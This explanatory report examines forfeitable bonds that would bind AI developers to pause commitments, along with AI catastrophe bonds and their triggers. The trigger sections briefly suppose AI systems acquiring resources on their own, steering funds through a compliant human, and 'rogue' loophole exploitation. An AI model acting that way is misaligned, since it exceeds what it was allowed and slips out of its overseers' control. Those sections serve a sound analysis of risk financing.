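Surety bonds are common in construction, where a contractor's performance bond covers failure, delay and defects, as *Quantifying Trust* (2026) notes. If Tarn broke its promise, the surety would pay the $5 billion and then recover it from Tarn under a separate agreement. Tarn would bear the loss as long as it was solvent, which is the main difference from insurance. But a surety that expects to recover its money worries mostly about Tarn going bankrupt, so it would probably study Tarn's accounts more closely than its training logs.

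Locked shares are cheaper but less predictable in value. If news of the breach cut Tarn's share price by 30%, the forfeit would shrink to $3.5 billion when it fell due. If the forbidden training made Tarn twice as valuable, the forfeit would double, which partly answers Patell and Guest's worry about deposits that become trivial. Shares can also target the people who make the decision. A chief executive who cares little about the company losing $5 billion of other people's money would probably still care about losing $200 million of their own shares.

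Few proposals for forfeitable bonds are specific to AI, and most of those cover agents rather than the companies that train models. *Quantifying Trust* combines escrow, collateral and underwriting to protect people who hire an agent. In *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026), agents could deposit computing time and forfeit it if they violated a contract or lost their safety rating, though the paper leaves the detailed design to later work. The closest match for development commitments is *Coordinated pausing* (2023), in which Alaga and Schuett propose that developers sign a contract with penalties for refusing to pause, which would fall due only after a breach.

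### How large the bond must be

The earlier comparison of pausing and defaulting assumed that Tarn would always lose its bond if it broke its promise. In practice it might get away with it. Let p be the chance that somebody finds a breach and the panel punishes it, B the size of the bond, and G what Tarn gains by training on instead of pausing. On average, breaking the promise earns Tarn

G − p × B,

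so the bond deters a breach only if

p × B ≥ G.

Suppose a rival is about to launch a strong model, and training through the pause would be worth $2 billion to Tarn. If p is 0.4, the bond must be at least

$2 billion ÷ 0.4 = $5 billion.

At 6%, that costs $300 million a year, even if no model ever crosses the threshold.

The largest developers could afford this. Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year at its third-quarter rate, so $300 million would be about 0.4% of revenue, and the full deposit would take less than 4% of the company's cash and short-term investments. A start-up with $500 million in revenue would have to spend 60% of it on the same bond. The start-up might gain less from a breach and so need a smaller bond, but a uniform requirement would favour the companies that are already ahead.

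Existing fines are far smaller. SB 53, California's transparency law for frontier developers, allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. At p = 0.4, the expected cost of one violation is $400,000, or one five-thousandth of what Tarn would gain. The European Union's AI Act allows fines for providers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or about $2 billion for a company with revenue of $68 billion. The expected cost of that fine is still only $0.8 billion at p = 0.4, and the fine applies to breaches of the Act, which may not include breaking a voluntary promise to pause.

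A bond can be smaller if breaches are easier to detect. With p at 0.8, Tarn would need to post only $2.5 billion. *AME* (2026), a paper on markets for contributors to generative AI, simulates the same trade-off. With 10% of cases audited, raising the stake from three to seven times the reward increased the chance of a safe outcome from about 15% to about 96%. Reputation also deterred cheating in the AME system, so these figures can't be applied directly to Tarn.

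The people setting the bond can't easily observe two of the quantities in the formula. Tarn knows much better than they do how much it would gain, and it acts on its own estimate of p. If it thinks the chance of punishment is 20%, a $5 billion bond won't deter it, even if the true chance is 40%. Reputation adds to the deterrent, since a developer caught breaking a promise may lose customers and staff as well as its deposit.

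The bond must also grow as the developer's business grows. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in one quarter. If Tarn's gain from a breach grew at that quarterly rate for a year, it would reach $9.3 billion, and the bond would have to rise from $5 billion to about $23 billion. Alaga and Schuett suggest tying penalties to revenue, which would avoid renegotiating the sum every few months.

### How insurance can defeat the bond

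Suppose Tarn insures 80% of its $5 billion bond. If the panel finds a breach, the insurer reimburses $4 billion and Tarn loses only $1 billion. Its expected loss falls to

0.4 × $1 billion = $0.4 billion,

against a gain of $2 billion. Breaking the promise now earns Tarn $1.6 billion on average, before counting the premium. If s is the insured share, the bond deters a breach only if

p × (1 − s) × B ≥ G,

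and the necessary bond rises to $25 billion.

An insurer that expected Tarn to cheat would charge a premium of at least $1.6 billion (0.4 × $4 billion), which would cancel the profit. If the insurer thought there was only a 5% chance that Tarn would cheat, a fair premium would be $80 million. Tarn pays the premium before it decides whether to pause, so the premium doesn't affect that decision, and Tarn would still cheat.

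A hedge against the cost of pausing still helps, as in the earlier comparison. If it paid Tarn $500 million, the bond could fall to $3.75 billion. A sensible rule would therefore let Tarn hedge the cost of pausing but not the loss of the bond.

Insurance law already does some of this. California, for instance, doesn't let insurers pay for losses that a policyholder causes wilfully. But Tarn could get the same protection without an insurance policy, either by buying event contracts that pay if the panel finds a breach or by making a private agreement with an investor who would reimburse it. The bond's terms would need to ban any arrangement that pays Tarn, its affiliates or its executives more when Tarn forfeits the bond. They could also require Tarn to hand any such payment to the trustee and let the trustee inspect its accounts.

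No ban could cover everyone with an interest in Tarn. An investment fund that owned shares in Tarn and several rivals might lose little if Tarn forfeited its bond, and could still press the company to keep training. Secret hedges would also be hard to find, especially abroad.

An insurer would try hard to prevent a breach but might be much less keen to report one. Some people might prefer to allow insurance because insurers monitor their customers. Boiler insurers have long employed engineers to inspect the boilers they cover, and a company with $4 billion at risk would want inspectors in Tarn's data centres. It could also refuse to cover a developer with poor controls. But once a breach had happened, the insurer would lose $4 billion if anybody found out.

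Covering only accidental breaches would be safer. For example, an engineer might restart a training run by mistake, and Tarn might stop it and report it the same day. But the panel would have to rule on whether the breach was deliberate, and Tarn would claim that every breach was an accident.

### Evidence from mines and oil wells

Environmental policy has used bonds of this kind the longest. In *A Flexible Assurance Bonding System for Improved Environmental Management* (1990), Robert Costanza and Charles Perrings proposed that a firm starting a risky project should deposit money equal to the best current estimate of the largest damage the project might cause. The firm would get its money back, with interest, only as it proved that the damage had not happened or would be smaller than feared, and it could get a refund sooner by paying for research.

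A developer couldn't post a bond on that scale, since the worst outcomes of advanced AI would cost more than any company owns. Tarn's bond is smaller because it only needs to make the breach unprofitable. If the breach led to a disaster, though, $5 billion might compensate very few of the people harmed.

In practice, clean-up bonds have often been far too small. In 2019 the US Government Accountability Office found that bonds for oil and gas wells on federal land averaged $2,122 per well in 2018, while plugging a well and restoring the site cost between about $20,000 and $145,000. An operator in financial trouble could therefore avoid clean-up costs of at least nine times its bond by abandoning the well. One reason bonds were so small was that the $10,000 minimum for a lease had not changed since 1960. The Bureau of Land Management raised it to $150,000 in 2024.

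Mining has had similar shortfalls. The company that ran the Summitville gold mine in Colorado abandoned it in 1992, leaving bonds of less than $10 million for a clean-up that cost more than $150 million. Some states also let large coal companies "self-bond", which meant relying on the company's own finances with no outside guarantee. Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy all filed for bankruptcy in 2015 and 2016 with more than $2 billion of self-bonds between them. Taxpayers faced the risk until the companies replaced much of this with outside guarantees. Tarn's locked shares would have some of the same weakness, because they would be worth least if Tarn was failing.

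Even modest bonds can change behaviour. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), by the economist Judson Boomhower, examines what happened after Texas began to require bonds from oil and gas producers. The small producers that left the industry tended to have poor environmental records. Well blowouts and water contamination then fell sharply. The bonds worked partly by keeping out firms that had planned to let someone else pay their costs.

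With these bonds, the chance of detecting a breach is high because an inspector can drive to an unplugged well and look at it. The main question is therefore whether the bond is large enough. A breach by Tarn would be harder to detect, because forbidden training happens inside a data centre that may look the same from outside whether or not the developer is keeping its promise.

### Proving a breach

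SB 53 shows how weak a commitment can be without verification. The law holds large developers to the safety frameworks they publish. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects that it provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. A July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described amendments that would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but the enacted law omitted that requirement. ARI (2026) wants federal legislation to require independent assurance of compliance.

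Embedded evaluators could give the panel much better evidence. A team at Tarn with the kind of access METR has at Anthropic would have a fair chance of noticing a large training run, but it might miss one that a few employees ran on separate machines. Tarn could also end the team's access, so the bond's terms should treat ending it as a breach in itself.

Compute records are another source of evidence, since a training run leaves chip reservations, scheduling logs and electricity bills. The bills alone prove little, because 10,000 chips may use about as much power answering customers' questions as training a model. The logs distinguish the two uses, but Tarn could alter its own logs. A cloud provider's logs are more trustworthy, but they help less if Tarn rents the chips through a partner that nobody is monitoring.

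Alaga and Schuett suggest using a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of a model's weights to check that a developer releases the same model that auditors tested. The panel could similarly use hashes to check that a known model had not changed during the pause, but it couldn't use them to detect a second model that Tarn has kept secret. Researchers can also improve their methods during a pause without training anything large, and Alaga and Schuett warn that this could cause a sudden jump in capability when training resumes.

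Inspections are valuable because they reduce the necessary bond. Suppose evaluators inspect Tarn once a month for six months, and each inspection has an independent 8% chance of producing proof of a breach. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.92⁶ ≈ 39%,

which is roughly the 0.4 used so far. If better access raised the chance to 20% per inspection, p would rise to about 74% and the bond could fall to $2.7 billion. Tarn would save almost $140 million a year in financing costs, enough to pay for a great many inspectors.

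Inspectors can also be wrong. If q is the chance that the panel finds a breach when Tarn has in fact paused, Tarn expects to lose q × B by keeping its promise. The condition becomes

(p − q) × B ≥ G.

If q is 5%, the bond rises to $5.7 billion, and an honest Tarn expects to lose about $290 million each time it pauses. Most developers would want strong rights of appeal before accepting such a bond.

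When fewer developers cheat, a larger share of the panel's breach findings are wrong. Suppose that developers cheat in 100 out of 1,000 bonded pauses, and that the panel detects 40% of breaches and wrongly finds a breach in 5% of honest pauses. It would find 40 real breaches and 45 false ones, so more than half of its findings would be wrong. A higher standard of proof would reduce these mistakes but let more real breaches go unpunished.

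The terms could penalise a developer less if it reports its own breach. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes safe harbours that may reduce the penalty for companies that find a violation through auditing, disclose it promptly and correct it, with exceptions for serious or bad-faith cases. Tarn might forfeit 10% of its bond for an accidental breach it reported within a week and the whole bond for one it hid.

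Some breaches leave no evidence that the panel could use. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a paper on agreements for AI agents, recommends automatic remedies only where records can establish that a failure happened. For example, a refund could be automatic when payment instructions don't match a service's statements. If no observation can distinguish failure from success, the parties must find more evidence or openly accept the risk. Records could establish that Tarn broke a promise not to train a model on more than 1,000 chips, but not that it broke a promise to "act responsibly".

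A developer with $5 billion at stake would prefer a promise that leaves room for interpretation, as many published commitments already do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded 12 developers on their policies for halting development when safety measures fall short. None scored above 50%, and eight scored 25% or less. xAI said that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks were "material and unjustifiable", which leaves it free to do nothing. Meta's policy applied only to models that would "uniquely enable" a threat, so a model as dangerous as one already on the market might not be covered.

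A bond could give developers another reason to promise less. An outside body could prevent this by writing a few standard promises with fixed tests and letting developers choose among them. People could then tell a developer that posted $5 billion on the strictest promise from one that posted the same sum on a promise it could hardly break.

Even a clear promise depends on the test that activates it. To avoid a pause, Tarn might train its model to solve only 59 tasks, staying below the threshold, or test it without the prompts that produce its best work. Alaga and Schuett suggest private test questions and varied evaluations that involve people, which would make such manipulation harder. The bond should also cover deliberate interference with the test, or Tarn could avoid the pause without breaking its promise.

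### Bonds that bind only together

A developer that posts a bond alone may lose business to rivals that keep training. A joint scheme could reduce that risk. For example, five leading developers could each be invited to deposit $5 billion with the same trustee, and the bonds would take effect only if at least four had done so by 31 March. If fewer than four did, the trustee would return their money with interest and none of them would be bound.

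If all five developers must join, any one of them can block the scheme, but if three are enough, two large competitors can train freely while the others pause. The terms could release everyone if an outsider caught up, but that might give a developer that wanted the scheme to collapse a reason to help the outsider.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models a related arrangement in which participants can pay a small cost before each interaction to commit to safe behaviour. The commitment stands only if everyone involved agrees. Some players sign and then cheat, and others stay out so that they can take risks freely. Forfeits discourage the cheats, but a joint bond can do little about those who stay out, except not take effect without them.

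*Coordinated pausing* describes a scheme that the bonded developers might promise to follow. Evaluators test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, and the other developers, once notified, stop work on similar models. Investigators study the problem during the pause, and work resumes when the models meet a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett leave open how to define "similar", which could decide whether developers forfeit $5 billion.

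A joint pause also makes cheating more tempting, because a developer that trains while all its rivals are idle could gain a long lead. If that doubled Tarn's gain from a breach to $4 billion, the bond would have to double to $10 billion at p = 0.4. However, rivals would watch one another closely and might hear about a breach from suppliers or new employees. If this raised p to 0.8, the original $5 billion would still be enough.

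Developers could also abuse the trigger. Alaga and Schuett warn that a leading company might dishonestly start a pause to hold back its competitors, and a company that had fallen behind might start one to catch up. Alaga and Schuett recommend transparent evaluations and protection for whistleblowers. The scheme could make developers forfeit part of their bond for a false alarm, but it would have to require proof of dishonesty, because otherwise companies would hesitate to report real dangers.

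Alaga and Schuett favour having one auditor test every participant's models and tell the others when to pause. *Response to coordinated pausing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that this would last, because unless the law required a single auditor, each developer would look for one competent enough to seem reasonable and lenient enough to be influenced. A joint bond could name the auditor in its terms, so that a developer couldn't switch without leaving the scheme. That would give the auditor a great deal of power, and the developers would want a way to replace it if it performed badly.

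### The competition-law problem

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they usually condemn, without considering the reasons, agreements to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a formal pausing agreement risks being treated as an agreement to limit output. The features that would make a pausing agreement work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties, would also help a plaintiff prove that it existed.

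A joint bond puts all of these features in writing. A developer that posts its bond on condition that three rivals post theirs is making an offer, which the rivals accept by posting theirs. Sending forfeited money to the other participants would look even worse, because they would profit from enforcing the restriction. Felstead thinks separate contracts with a common auditor would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still reduce another's output.

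Courts may not accept safety as an excuse for limiting competition. Felstead cites a case in which engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. A court might treat catastrophic AI risks differently, but a developer's lawyers would have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

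Developers risk being sued over a coordinated slowdown. By 21 September 2026, a plaintiff had accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of coordinating one that could harm paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*, 2026). On 12 September, Amodei had called for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX had publicly supported him.

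The government has been reluctant to grant an antitrust exemption. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for some safety conversations, but FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, also objected to letting a few companies write the rules under a waiver. A $5 billion deposit would strengthen his objection if only the largest companies could afford it.

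Officials have been more open to narrower cooperation. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division offered to meet any frontier developer with a specific concern. He also alluded to a 2014 policy statement that allows companies to share technical information about cyber threats. That statement could help developers warn one another about a dangerous capability, but it doesn't settle whether they may agree on the pace of development or the timing of releases. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* finds that existing statutes, including one for joint research, offer only partial protection.

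The companies could ask the Justice Department to review a joint bond before they posted it. A favourable answer would reduce the risk, but Felstead notes that a federal decision not to challenge the bond doesn't bind state attorneys general. Each developer could also post its own bond without consulting the others or making its bond conditional on theirs. This would be much safer legally, but it would leave each developer exposed to competition from rivals that had made no commitment.

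A law would solve the problem more cleanly. Felstead argues that developers would not be conspiring if they stopped at specified capability thresholds because Congress required it, though he thinks Congress is unlikely to act soon. The same law could require every frontier developer to post a bond, so none would have to wait for its rivals to go first.

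## Catastrophe bonds tied to AI incidents

Under a forfeitable bond, a developer loses money if it breaks a promise, but the victims of an AI disaster may receive very little. A catastrophe bond raises money to cover the damage, whether or not anyone broke a promise. Insurers have used these bonds since the 1990s to prepare for hurricanes and earthquakes, and more recently for cyberattacks.

Catastrophe bonds for AI exist only as proposals. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that none had formed by June 2026. The trade publication Artemis lists a record 48 new transactions between April and June in its *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026), and AI is not a named risk in any of them.

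### How the money moves

In December 2025 the insurer Beazley bought $300 million of protection through a catastrophe bond, a record for cyber risk. Beazley insures companies against cyberattacks, and one severe attack could bring claims from many of them at once. Artemis' *PoleStar Re Ltd. (Series 2026-1)* gives the terms.

The issuer, PoleStar Re, is a Bermuda special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company that exists only to carry out such deals. It sold $300 million of notes to investors and keeps the money as collateral, which an SPV typically holds in safe assets. Beazley pays a premium, which PoleStar Re passes on to the investors as a "spread" on top of the interest the collateral earns. If a cyber event costs Beazley more than an agreed amount before the end of 2028, PoleStar Re pays Beazley out of the collateral, and the investors lose that part of their principal. Otherwise, they get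 all their principal back.

Beazley could have bought all of this cover from a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers. But a reinsurer might run short of money after a very large disaster, whereas the SPV already holds the full sum.

The notes come in three classes. The table gives the final size and spread of each class, along with the loss range and expected loss that Artemis reported when the sale began.

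| Class | Size | Beazley's losses it helps to cover | Expected loss per year | Spread per year | Spread ÷ expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $140 million | $1 billion to $1.4 billion | 0.82% | 7% | 8.5 |
| B | $100 million | $600 million to $1 billion | 1.31% | 9% | 6.9 |
| C | $60 million | $500 million to $600 million | 2.05% | 10.5% | 5.1 |

The expected loss is the share of principal that a computer model predicts investors will lose in an average year. The last column, which investors call the multiple, measures how well the bond pays them for the risk.

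If an attack costs Beazley $800 million, class C loses its whole $60 million, class B loses half of its principal, and class A loses nothing. Beazley receives $110 million. In a year without such an attack, Beazley pays about $25 million in spreads and receives nothing.

### A bond that charges unsafe developers more

In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, published on the website AI Frontiers, Reti and Weil (2026) propose that AI developers sponsor catastrophe bonds. They argue that ordinary insurers can't cover extreme AI risks, because there is no record of past losses and a single disaster could cost more than any insurer owns. Hedge funds and specialist funds already take on similar risks from natural disasters. A developer would pay these funds a coupon through a special-purpose vehicle, which would release the collateral after a defined AI disaster. Regulators could also make a minimum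 amount of cover a condition of a developer's licence.

The coupon is unusual because each developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge that depends on its score in a Catastrophic Risk Index. An industry consortium or a standards body would compile the index from safety assessments by groups such as METR and Apollo Research. Developers would have to publish measures of their risks and admit outside auditors. A developer that dropped a promise to test its models might get a worse score and pay a higher surcharge.

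Linking the coupon to the developer's score would have little effect on a large commitment. Suppose Tarn, the invented developer, buys $100 million of cover and pays a coupon of 10% to 14% depending on its score. The best score would save it $4 million a year compared with the worst. That might persuade Tarn to report incidents more carefully, but it is far less than the $500 million that a six-month pause would cost. For the four-point difference to equal that cost in one year, Tarn would need $12.5 billion of cover.

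Reti runs a start-up that measures AI risk (AI Frontiers author page, *Daniel Reti*), so he has a stake in demand for such scores.

Reti and Weil calculate the coupon from an expected loss L and a risk multiple m:

coupon = L + m × L.

They estimate L at 2% and m at 4 to 6, which gives a coupon of 10% to 14%. They also think five large developers might each pay about $10 million a year. The $50 million total would support about $357 million of cover at 14% ($50 million ÷ 0.14) or $500 million at 10%. They expect that regulation and growing confidence could raise the cover to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

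### How the estimates compare with the market

Reti and Weil don't calculate their multiple in the usual way. By the standard measure, which Artemis tracks in *Catastrophe bonds and ILS average multiple by year*, a coupon of 10% to 14% on an expected loss of 2% is a multiple of 5 to 7. New bonds in the second quarter of 2026 had an average multiple of only 2.29, down from 3.14 a year earlier, and an average spread of 6.63%.

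Most of those bonds cover storms and earthquakes, which have long records. Beazley's class C notes, which paid 10.5%, are a better comparison because their expected loss was almost the same as Reti and Weil's 2%. At the bottom of the proposed range, investors would therefore be pricing the risk of an AI disaster about the same as that of a cyberattack, even though insurers have far more claims data on cyberattacks. If investors wanted 10 times the expected loss, the coupon would be 20% and the same $50 million would buy only $250 million of cover.

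The 2% expected loss is harder to defend than the multiple, because there is no accepted model of AI disasters. An investor who thought the true figure was equally likely to be 1% or 9% would use 5%. At a multiple of 5, the coupon would be 25%, and the $50 million would buy $200 million of cover.

Finding enough investors looks easier. The average deal in the second quarter was $236 million, and the insurer State Farm raised $1.5 billion in one transaction. Investors held $65.6 billion of catastrophe bonds at the end of June, so $500 million of AI bonds would add less than 1%. Even $5 billion would add about 8%, though that would be a lot to concentrate on a handful of AI companies.

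*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that some researchers hope the price of AI catastrophe bonds would reveal how likely a disaster is. This is difficult because the price also depends on what multiple of the expected loss investors demand. If an AI bond paid 12%, the expected loss could be 2% at a multiple of 6, or 5.2% at the market's average multiple of 2.29. Comparing two developers' bonds with identical terms would be more useful, because investors would probably demand a similar multiple for both. Reti and Weil suggest that a lack of buyers would be a sign that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. It could also mean that investors didn't understand the trigger.

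### What would trigger a payout

In one of the three kinds of trigger that Reti and Weil discuss, a bond could pay when a court awards damages against the developer. This trigger is accurate but slow, so victims might wait years for money, and investors would not know in the meantime whether they would get their principal back.

A parametric trigger uses a measurable event instead. Wind speed is a typical example for a hurricane bond, and Reti and Weil's example for AI is a system that, on its own, gains access to more than a set amount of resources. A bond with this trigger would pay out faster, but somebody has to define the event. For example, a reader of the AI Frontiers newsletter asks whether an AI system controls a fund if the account is in the name of a human who does whatever the AI wants.

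Parametric triggers also carry basis risk. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, give the example of a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed computers around the world in 2024. A cyber bond that paid only after a malicious attack would have paid nothing, although many businesses lost money.

The last kind of trigger depends on AI-related losses across the whole industry. This avoids arguments about which developer caused the damage, but each developer shares the cost of its competitors' mistakes. Reti and Weil think the index-linked surcharge could restore some of the incentive to be careful. They also suggest combining triggers, so that a measured technical failure moves the money into escrow and a court's finding of liability releases it.

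Catastrophe bonds rarely use parametric triggers. Of the $11.3 billion that sponsors raised in the second quarter of 2026, 81% had an indemnity trigger, which pays according to the sponsor's own losses. Another 15% used an index of industry losses, and about 3% used a parametric trigger alone. Yet Leung and colleagues attribute the lack of AI bonds to the absence of an accepted parametric trigger.

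Cyber bonds suggest that AI bonds may be able to use indemnity triggers. *Cyber bonds and their pricing models* (2019) concluded that indemnity and industry-loss triggers couldn't be used for its proposed cyber securities, but Beazley has since sold several cyber bonds with indemnity triggers. Beazley could do this because it already had policies that defined a covered loss and staff who checked the claims.

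An AI developer has neither, so an insurer with many AI customers would be a more natural sponsor. It would also have good reason to want the cover. Leung and colleagues describe how one faulty model could produce claims from many businesses that depend on it. They cite Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who called this "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk" that insurers can't readily price. But some insurers are excluding AI from their ordinary policies, and the market for policies that expressly cover it is small. Until that market grows, an insurer would have few AI losses to pass on to investors.

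### What cyber bonds show

Investors have been willing to buy a technological risk with a short history. PoleStar Re's first cyber catastrophe bond, which matured in January 2026, raised $140 million. Beazley originally sought $200 million from the $300 million bond, but strong demand let it raise more and pay class C investors less than it first offered. It sought at least another $200 million from a fifth bond in November, according to Artemis' *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond* (2026).

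The market is still narrow. In late 2025 Artemis reported that some cyber bonds maturing in early 2026 were unlikely to be replaced, and no new bonds in the second quarter of 2026 covered anything but natural catastrophes. But investors do accept some risk of deliberate human harm. In March 2026 the British terrorism reinsurer Pool Re raised $134.5 million, according to Artemis' *Q1 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026).

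Sponsors increasingly combine cyber risk with property risk in the same deal, as the lawyer Brad Adderley explains in Mondaq's *Commingling Of Risks* (2026). An insurer could add AI risk to a hurricane bond in the same way. This might make the first sale easier, because AI would account for only part of the possible loss. But the bond would have one price for both risks, so nobody could tell how much of it was for AI risk.

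Catastrophe bonds can also pay for prevention. GARP (2025), an association of risk managers, describes a North Carolina storm bond called Cape Lookout Re. If losses stay low enough, an amount based on a spread of 0.35% goes into an account that helps homeowners strengthen their roofs. An AI bond could fund safety research in the same way, but 0.35% of $500 million is only $1.75 million a year.

### Bonds with triggers that developers write

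*AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) proposes a similar instrument for AI systems that companies already sell. It would cover harm from "rogue" behaviour, such as exploiting a loophole in an instruction or repeatedly giving confident false answers where accuracy matters. An escrow account would hold investors' money and pay it to victims after a payout event.

Reti and Weil start from standard triggers, whereas Papyshev and colleagues would let each developer write its own. They argue that outsiders can't foresee how AI systems will fail and that a fixed list would soon be out of date. A developer would have to define in advance what could go wrong, and independent auditors would assess that definition and the developer's safety procedures.

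Their mathematical model shows how the developer's safety affects what it must pay investors. Let Z be the AI system's impact, which is positive if the system does good and negative if it does harm. Investors think Z follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly fatter tails than the normal one. Its mean is μ, and s measures how widely the possible impacts vary. The bond pays out if Z falls to a threshold τ or below, so the chance of a payout is

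F = 1 ÷ (1 + e^((μ − τ) ÷ s)).

An investor has $1 to invest. A safe asset turns it into r, and the bond turns it into R if there is no payout and into nothing if there is. The investor's satisfaction from having w dollars is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−aw),

where a measures risk aversion. Each extra dollar adds less satisfaction than the one before, and satisfaction never exceeds 1. The safe asset gives 1 − e^(−ar). The bond gives 1 − e^(−aR) with probability 1 − F, and u(0), which is zero, with probability F.

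If the bond gave more satisfaction on average than the safe asset, investors would buy it and push its return down. If it gave less, they would sell. The two must therefore match:

(1 − F)(1 − e^(−aR)) = 1 − e^(−ar).

Solving for the return that the developer must offer gives

R = −(1 ÷ a) × ln(1 − (1 − e^(−ar)) ÷ (1 − F)).

If a = 1, r = 1.04 and F = 2%, then R is about 1.078, so the developer pays about 7.8% when the safe asset pays 4%. A risk-neutral investor would need only 1.04 ÷ 0.98, or about 1.061.

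The table uses invented values for the AI system to show what changes R.

| Change | μ | s | τ | Chance of payout | Required R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.57 | −10 | 2.0% | 1.078 |
| The system does more good on average | 2 | 2.57 | −10 | 0.9% | 1.057 |
| Its impact is more predictable | 0 | 2.00 | −10 | 0.7% | 1.052 |
| The developer chooses a more extreme trigger | 0 | 2.57 | −15 | 0.3% | 1.045 |

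Papyshev and colleagues' first proposition is that R falls as μ rises. Better safety work moves the whole distribution away from the threshold, so a payout becomes less likely and investors accept a lower return.

Their second proposition is that R rises with s as long as μ is above τ. If a developer explains its system better, investors consider both very good and very bad results less likely. Only the very bad results can cost them their principal, so they again accept a lower return. If μ were below τ, a payout would be the normal outcome, and more certainty would make it more likely. Papyshev and colleagues exclude that case because governments or customers would probably reject such a system.

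As the last row of the table shows, the developer saves more by covering fewer disasters than by making its system safer. Papyshev and colleagues expect investors to demand a higher return if a trigger is too vague or too narrow. They are probably right about vague triggers, but in their own model a narrow trigger lowers R, because it makes a payout less likely, which is good for investors. Auditors might rate the narrow trigger poorly, but an investor who understood the terms would still be happy to hold the bond. A regulator would have to set minimum triggers to protect victims.

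The model is also a better guide to the direction of prices than to their level. With a at 1, the developer pays 3.8 points above the safe rate for an expected loss of 2%, a multiple of 1.9. To reach the 10% that Reti and Weil use as their minimum, a has to be about 2.3. But the equation has a solution only if

F < e^(−ar),

and at that level of risk aversion investors would refuse any bond with more than a 9% chance of a payout, whatever it paid. Real investors are less strict. In the second quarter of 2026 they bought notes from a storm bond called Hestia Re with an expected loss of 13.09%, for a spread of 26%. One reason for the difference is that the model's investor puts everything into a single bond, whereas a real fund can hold dozens.

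### Who loses money after a disaster

When an AI catastrophe bond pays out, the investors lose their principal and the developer gets money toward its costs. This is almost the reverse of a forfeitable bond, and it could make a developer less careful.

Reti and Weil reply that an unsafe developer would pay a higher coupon, and Papyshev and colleagues make the same argument about yields. This works only if investors or auditors notice the danger before a disaster. A developer that secretly broke a commitment would keep paying the lower rate. The bond's terms could reduce this problem by making the developer bear the first part of any loss, much as Beazley's investors pay nothing until its losses exceed $500 million. They could also let the SPV pay the victims and then recover the money from a developer that had broken a commitment.

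*Underwriting the Agent Economy* points to another model from nuclear power, where operators own a mutual insurer called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. Because they share its losses, they have reason to check one another's safety. Holders of a catastrophe bond could sell it if they became worried, but would find it much harder to inspect a developer.

Papyshev and colleagues would rely on auditors paid by the developers. They compare this conflict of interest to the one at credit-rating agencies and propose several safeguards. A neutral body would assign auditors in rotation from an approved pool, so developers couldn't choose lenient ones. Auditors couldn't sell other services to the same developer, and an oversight board would review some reports at random. These rules would make it harder to buy a good rating, but they wouldn't help if every auditor lacked the access or methods to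 find the danger. Papyshev and colleagues also concede that auditors can only certify a developer's procedures, because some AI behaviour is unpredictable.

### Losses at the worst time

Catastrophe bonds appeal to investors partly because hurricanes don't depend on the stock market. The bonds "remained stable" when President Trump's tariff announcements unsettled other markets, according to the reinsurer Swiss Re in Bloomberg's *Catastrophe-Bond Risk Premia Drop to Rates Last Seen in 2022*. But an AI disaster would probably also cause AI shares to fall, so investors would lose on their bonds and their shares together.

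Reti and Weil suggest that investors could collect the coupon and bet against technology shares at the same time. Suppose a fund owns $100 million of AI catastrophe bonds that pay 12%, and it expects that a disaster would cut AI share prices by 40%. To recover its $100 million in a disaster, it must short $250 million of shares. If the shares instead rise by 20% in a quiet year, the fund loses $50 million on the short position and earns $12 million from the bonds.

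Put options would limit that loss, but one-year puts struck at today's price on $250 million of shares would cost roughly $40 million, even at a moderate volatility of 40%. Puts that pay only after a steep fall would be cheaper but protect less. Most investors would probably hold a small, unhedged amount of the bond and ask for a higher coupon.

### Why developers might not buy the cover

Tomei and colleagues use a simple formula for how a company values a risky investment:

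risk-adjusted value = E(X) − λ × σ(X),

where E(X) is the average result, σ(X) is its standard deviation and λ measures how much the company dislikes uncertainty. They examine insurance, auditing, procurement rules and investors' checks as ways for markets to influence AI companies, and they think a large AI incident may prompt a market in catastrophe bonds.

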